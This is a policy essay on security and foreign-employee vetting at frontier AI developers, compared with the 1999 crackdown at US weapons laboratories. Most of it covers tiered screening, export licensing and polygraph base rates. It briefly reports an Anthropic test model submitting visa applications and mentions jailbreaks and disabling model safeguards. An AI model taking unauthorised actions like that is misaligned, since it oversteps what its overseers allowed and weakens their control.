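Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, cited by Just Security. A deemed export rule would reach fewer people than this, because many of these researchers are citizens or permanent residents and the figure includes Americans who studied overseas. In a second count, 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, and 72 percent of Chinese-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions. Even a restriction on Chinese nationals alone would therefore seriously affect the companies.

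### How a technology control plan works

Companies that handle export-controlled technology usually manage foreign employees' access through a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may see what. An aerospace firm, for example, first works out which of its designs are controlled and which jobs require them. It then screens the people in those jobs and uses locked rooms and computer permissions to keep everyone else out. If a foreign engineer needs a controlled design, the firm applies for a license and keeps her away from the design until the government decides. The Commerce Department also expects the firm to train its staff, audit itself, and have its senior managers commit to the plan.

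The plan needs adjusting for AI. A firm can lock up a file, but a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored anywhere. Just Security therefore proposes that developers record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. It also proposes vetting people according to the damage they could do:

| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, no sensitive access | Check of immigration status and of government watch lists |
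| Unreleased models, or tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks | Review of travel, foreign contacts, and business or financial ties |
| Ability to move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | Much closer scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks modeled on those for security clearances |

The plan's obvious advantage is that most foreign employees would hardly notice it. As evidence, the article cites the decades-long use of such plans by defense contractors, chipmakers and universities, but it gives no figures on how often they have prevented a leak. The middle tier would also fall more heavily on Chinese employees, a problem familiar from the Wen Ho Lee case. But such screening would at least allow an investigator to clear someone, which a ban on a nationality does not.

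Some cases would still need a license. Companies can share certain controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without one, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person, and officials study that person's résumé for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. Military technology falls under separate, stricter rules, and the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. A developer cannot always predict which rules a model's answer will fall under, so it might have to keep employees who are Chinese nationals out of tests designed to draw out weapons information.

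State law makes private vetting harder. In California, where most of the leading developers are based, an employer who hires an investigator to look into someone's background must tell the person, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a company cannot show a job candidate its counterintelligence assessment. Just Security welcomed the offer in the June memorandum partly because the government could keep the sensitive details and send the company only a recommendation. Its article does not discuss the risk that an employee might then lose access to a project without learning why or being able to correct a mistake.

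Some developers have meanwhile recruited former intelligence officials who know the government's methods. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, the recently retired director of the NSA, on its board in June 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic formed a national security advisory council that included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Such people can tell a company how foreign intelligence services operate, but recruiting them does not give it access to classified files on its job applicants.

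### The unpublished framework

The process that Trump ordered on June 2 took shape in private. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. By mid-October the administration had a framework but had not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system and asked which models it covered, who had access to the framework itself, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

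Officials have a reason for some secrecy, since publishing the threshold for dangerous capabilities could show an adversary which models are worth stealing. But developers cannot plan for a threshold they do not know, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats competing companies alike. The framework's voluntary status is also less reassuring after June. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler pointed to the powers he had just used against Anthropic.

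Two proposals from November would put the government openly in charge. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies and DOE's national laboratories define hazard levels for AI, much as DOE does for nuclear facilities. They would publish the levels, and the safeguards each one requires, within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. This comes close to RAND's first approach. On November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions.

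Published standards would address the complaint that Meeks and Anthropic both made about the June letter, because every developer would know the rules in advance. They would also require many more people who understand both security and AI. Kessler's bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million for export controls alone. He told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

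## How far the laboratory record applies to AI developers

Several writers who want stronger security at AI companies cite the weapons laboratories as a precedent, though mostly their wartime years. In *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) describe the fenced town of Los Alamos in 1943 and ask whether the government could guard an AI project the same way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any mental work people can. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) likens the leading companies to private nuclear facilities. Neither article discusses the crackdown of 1999. Applying that later record to AI companies therefore requires inference, most of which can't be checked because the companies publish too little about their staff and security.

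### How the two settings differ

| | Weapons laboratories in the late 1990s | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The government, which paid contractors to run them | Private companies |
| Foreign nationals | 459 in technical jobs at Los Alamos, all on unclassified work | Some have access to unreleased models and model weights |
| Line between secret and open work | Set by classification law, with a vague area around it | None that officials and companies agree on |
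| Pay | Below industry | Very high, reaching $500,000 even for some counterintelligence staff |
| Main target for theft | Warhead designs and the know-how to build from them | One file, plus the methods used to produce it |

A country that stole a warhead design still had to build the warhead, while someone who steals model weights needs only enough computers to run them. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compared such a theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison leaves out how quickly models become outdated. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and its successor in June, while a warhead design can stay useful for decades. But a developer could lose most of its lead through a single theft of current weights, so preventing theft matters more than catching the thief.

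AI developers also sell access to the models they are guarding, whereas weapons designers never had to let the public query their codes. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported a warning from the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency that Chinese AI companies were using distillation to copy American models from their answers. Distillation doesn't require a spy or a visitor inside the company, so the laboratories' personnel rules would not stop it. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that outsiders cannot extract its secrets.

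Private ownership gives developers a stronger motive to protect themselves than the laboratories' contractors had. The University of California kept its fee, and often a good security rating, while inspectors found repeated lapses, whereas an AI company that loses its weights loses its main product. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Los Alamos had the equivalent of 1.1 such staff in the mid-1990s. The three laboratories' combined counterintelligence budget for fiscal 1996 was $905,000, which would have paid for fewer than two people at $500,000 each, or about four if the budget is adjusted for inflation.

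A company's motive to prevent theft is limited because the company does not bear all the harm. If a foreign government used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power grids, most of the damage would fall on others. Salesmanship also accounts for part of the demand for the new hires. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites the chief executive of Strider, a company that sells protection against such espionage, as saying that big technology companies are targets in the same way countries are.

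Laboratories and AI developers have also begun to work together. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes Los Alamos's use of OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, and it warns that spies may target the less protected partner instead of the laboratory. The rules for the two partners differ. Since April 2025 a law has barred Chinese citizens without US residence from entering the parts of Los Alamos that support weapons work unless they have a waiver, but it does not stop them from helping OpenAI build the models that the laboratory uses.

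### Foreign recruits

AI developers resemble the laboratories most closely in recruitment. Foreign-born or foreign-educated people made up about 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023, and foreign nationals made up 53 percent of postdoctoral applicants at Los Alamos before the crackdown. The AI figure includes many people who are now citizens, and no company publishes its own count of foreign nationals. According to Just Security, the share of researchers at leading AI conferences who earned their first degree in China rose by nine percentage points in the five years to 2024.

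The laboratories lost foreign scientists mostly to American universities and companies. AI developers face those competitors and China, which, according to Just Security, has tried to recruit top researchers with no ties to the country. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that the Chinese Communist Party had tempted or coerced AI researchers into moving there. China has had limited success so far. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had made the opposite journey, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. It added that the Trump administration had made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners, so that ratio may change.

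High pay would probably make AI researchers more tolerant of badges, searches and locked rooms than the computer scientists who left Los Alamos in 2000 for higher salaries elsewhere. But it would not keep them from leaving for a competitor that paid as much and had fewer rules. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live somewhere remote would join a start-up. If security rules applied only to the largest developers, some of the best people might move to smaller companies with weaker protection and take what they knew with them.

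Pay cannot make up for a ban on foreign researchers' access. The foreign postdoctoral fellows at Los Alamos did unclassified science that the weapons program could do without for a while, but foreign researchers at AI companies work on the main product. The June 2026 controls cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from its best released models. A permanent version would therefore do more damage than the 1999 moratorium did. The damage would also come sooner, because the laboratories mainly lost future recruits, while a company would lose part of its current team.

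*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, proposed a faster route to citizenship for such employees. OpenAI would benefit, since citizens are exempt from nationality rules. Citizenship would not protect employees from suspicion, however, just as it did not protect Wen Ho Lee, a citizen since 1974.

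### Fear of reporting errors

Baker and Hamilton argued in 2000 that employees who expect punishment hide their mistakes. At an AI company, both the staff and the company itself would face this pressure. In October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, told developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of the leaders, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, was to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

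Read literally, the warning threatens companies that hide or neglect a problem, not those that merely have one. The University of California drew the same distinction when it disciplined staff over the missing hard drives. But Richardson's zero-tolerance policy also contained careful exceptions, which he left out when he described it to Congress. A developer deciding how to describe a flaw would remember how abruptly the government had acted against Anthropic in June over a jailbreak that the company considered minor. The developer would have reason to report flaws promptly, but also to avoid testing its own models too hard.

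A developer's computers can record every attempt to open or copy a model's weights, so the company can detect some errors even if no employee admits to them. Los Alamos lacked this advantage in 2000, when nobody had to sign for the drives. Outsiders also test released models, and researchers at Amazon found the June jailbreak. But outsiders cannot see failures in models still under development, as in the task force's first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The government depends on companies to report such incidents candidly, and companies depend on their employees to do the same.

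### Rules written far from the work

DOE's rules reached scientists through several layers of officials. Some of the rules, such as the order to shut down computers on leaving a room, made ordinary work impossible. Officials who know little about AI could easily make similar mistakes.

Such mistakes would be more common at AI companies, which have no settled line between secret and open work. At the laboratories, a warhead's dimensions were classified by law, and the confusion concerned a smaller body of sensitive unclassified information. At an AI company, most of the work falls into that unclear category. A researcher may publish one training method, keep another confidential and use both in the same model. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect these methods, which he called algorithmic secrets, as urgently as the weights. But hundreds of people know the methods, and they change jobs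 often. A rule broad enough to cover the methods would leave staff unsure what they could discuss, as the deemed export rules did at the laboratories.

Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model, so the most severe precautions would affect only small groups. The National Academies' 1999 advice to put high fences around narrow areas suits model weights even better than it suited warhead designs.

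Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, may let the AI industry set up its own organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Mitch and colleagues at RAND thought industry involvement would make standards more realistic and give companies a sense of ownership, but would probably also make the standards more lenient. The laboratories' history supports the point about leniency, since Los Alamos and Sandia checked very few foreign visitors when DOE left the choice to them.

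### Screening everyone at an invented company

The National Research Council's figures on the polygraph apply to a company as well as to a laboratory. Imagine a developer with 5,000 employees, five of them spies. The company is invented, and nobody knows how many spies work at real ones. Suppose it uses a test as accurate as the one in the council's example, and that its managers choose between testing everyone and testing only the 200 people who can reach the weights, one of whom is a spy:

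| | Everyone, low cutoff | Everyone, high cutoff | 200 people, low cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies caught | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | The only spy, four times in five |
| Innocent people flagged | about 800 | about 20 | about 32 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 | about 1 in 40 |

If each case took one investigator two weeks, a team of 33 would need almost a year to investigate the 800 people flagged at the low cutoff. Meanwhile the company would have to keep all of them away from sensitive work or let four spies keep doing it.

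Testing 200 people is much more practical, but it would not protect the company from the four spies among the other 4,800 employees, who could still learn its methods. The third column also looks better partly because of the assumption that one of the 200 is a spy. If spies were as rare in that group as in the whole company, a flagged person would again have only about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy.

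A private developer could probably not run this program on its own authority, because the legal exception that let DOE test its contractors covered nuclear defense work. But the arithmetic also applies to other kinds of blanket screening, such as software that looks for unusual employee behavior. Los Alamos had such a program in 1993, and its warning about Lee went unheeded among many others. An alarm that goes off only when someone copies the model weights would be far more useful, because very few people ever have an innocent reason to copy them.

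### Scandal setting the pace

In 1999 a newspaper story prompted a security crackdown at the national laboratories after two decades of audits had failed to. AI companies had a comparable event in October 2026. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an engineer who had worked there since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations, not with espionage, and the accusations are unproven. Clayton nevertheless said in the department's announcement that the case showed why the president's task force was so important.

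Dwoskin and colleagues wrote that the arrest had set off a fierce debate about foreign employees in Silicon Valley. They reported that the engineer was a permanent resident who had lived in the United States for more than a decade. Both the June controls and the 2024 bar at the weapons laboratories exempt permanent residents, so a similar ban at AI companies would not have kept him out. The 1999 moratorium on foreign visitors would not have applied to Lee either, because he was a US citizen.

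OpenAI handled its part better than Los Alamos did. According to the department, OpenAI's staff found the recorder about two days after someone installed it, while Los Alamos never learned when its hard drives left the vault.

By early December, Congress was considering three bills on frontier AI and devoting several hearings to suspicions that Nvidia chips had reached China through one of the company's customers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a scandal pushed such a bill through, for the first year and a half officials would have the power to stop a company but few published standards for deciding when to use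 it.

The bills mostly concern dangerous behavior by models, not theft, and there is no evidence yet that the arrest or the Nvidia affair led to them. But both events give members of Congress reason to act quickly, as the Lee case did.

### Two readings of the precedent

Critics of the 1999 measures see them as proof that a crackdown harms the work it is supposed to protect, and they can point to the lost recruits, the frightened staff and the 2004 shutdown. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that current research security rules are excluding talented people with foreign connections, and that the government should concentrate on risky technologies and on the private companies that own most of them. Just Security warns that treating every foreign employee as a presumed risk would undermine the American lead in AI.

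The evidence supports this reading well on recruitment but less well on the work itself. The weapons laboratories met most of their deadlines throughout, and a National Research Council committee found their science healthy in 2013. They also had a guaranteed customer and decades to recover. An AI developer whose rivals release new models every few months has neither, so it could lose its market position after a disruption that Los Alamos survived.

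Defenders of firm rules argue that the laboratories ignored warnings for twenty years, and that by 1999 Congress no longer trusted DOE to fix anything without a threat. On this view, the rules were harsh because the laboratories had delayed, and AI companies now risk the same outcome by delaying too. In 2024 Gladstone AI's investigators found minimal security and cavalier attitudes among AI professionals, some of whom ran experiments on laptops without proper supervision (The Washington Times, 2024). A year later, according to Arnold, the same firm described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese theft of technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

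The case for starting early is stronger for AI than it was for warheads. Arnold points out that secure data centers take years to build while models improve in months, so a government that waited for a theft would have only bans ready to impose. Feldman and colleagues, also citing national security, want Washington to take responsibility now.

Still, it is hard to show that earlier rules would have prevented the crackdown. President Clinton had ordered reforms a year before the espionage story broke, and the W88 information may have leaked from somewhere DOE's rules did not cover. Early rules can also be bad, as DOE's polygraph screening showed.

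The two readings conflict less than their supporters suggest, because critics mostly object to the kind of rules that DOE and Congress imposed, while defenders mostly object to how late the rules came.

### Choices that both readings support

Rules that get stricter with risk would satisfy both sides. Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated, require safety evaluations and protected weights for the middle tier, and reserve clearances and government-audited data centers for the most dangerous systems. The clearances are a serious drawback because the government normally gives them only to citizens, so requiring them for everyone working on a company's best model would shut out many of the people who built it. Just Security's version grades employees by what they can access, which would confine the problem to the few who can move weights or switch off safeguards. It also judges people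 by their contacts and conduct, not by nationality alone.

Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries got better compliance when they matched requirements to a firm's risk and capacity and consulted the people affected. Consultation takes little effort, and it would probably have revealed the problem with the rule that forced Los Alamos scientists to shut down their programs. At AI developers, it should include researchers as well as executives, who have commercial reasons to ask for weaker rules.

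Both readings also support letting people report errors without automatic punishment. Critics want this because fear damages morale, and defenders need it because they cannot enforce rules if nobody reports breaches. RAND's design for mandatory standards includes incident reports, whistleblower protection, plans for correcting faults, and escalating penalties. A company or regulator could still punish concealment severely. The laboratories never tried such a system long enough to show that it works, so the argument rests on what employees said and how the hard drives disappeared.

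Some controls do not depend on any one person's honesty. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's former chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency began requiring two authorized people to approve its riskiest tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013. Richardson had imposed a similar rule on file transfers at the weapons laboratories in 1999. Such a rule for model weights would stop a lone thief of any nationality and would hardly affect recruitment.

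Good outside inspection is harder to arrange. The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. DOE itself gave Los Alamos its top security rating shortly before the hard drives went missing. An auditor that a company chooses and pays would have an incentive to rate that company generously.
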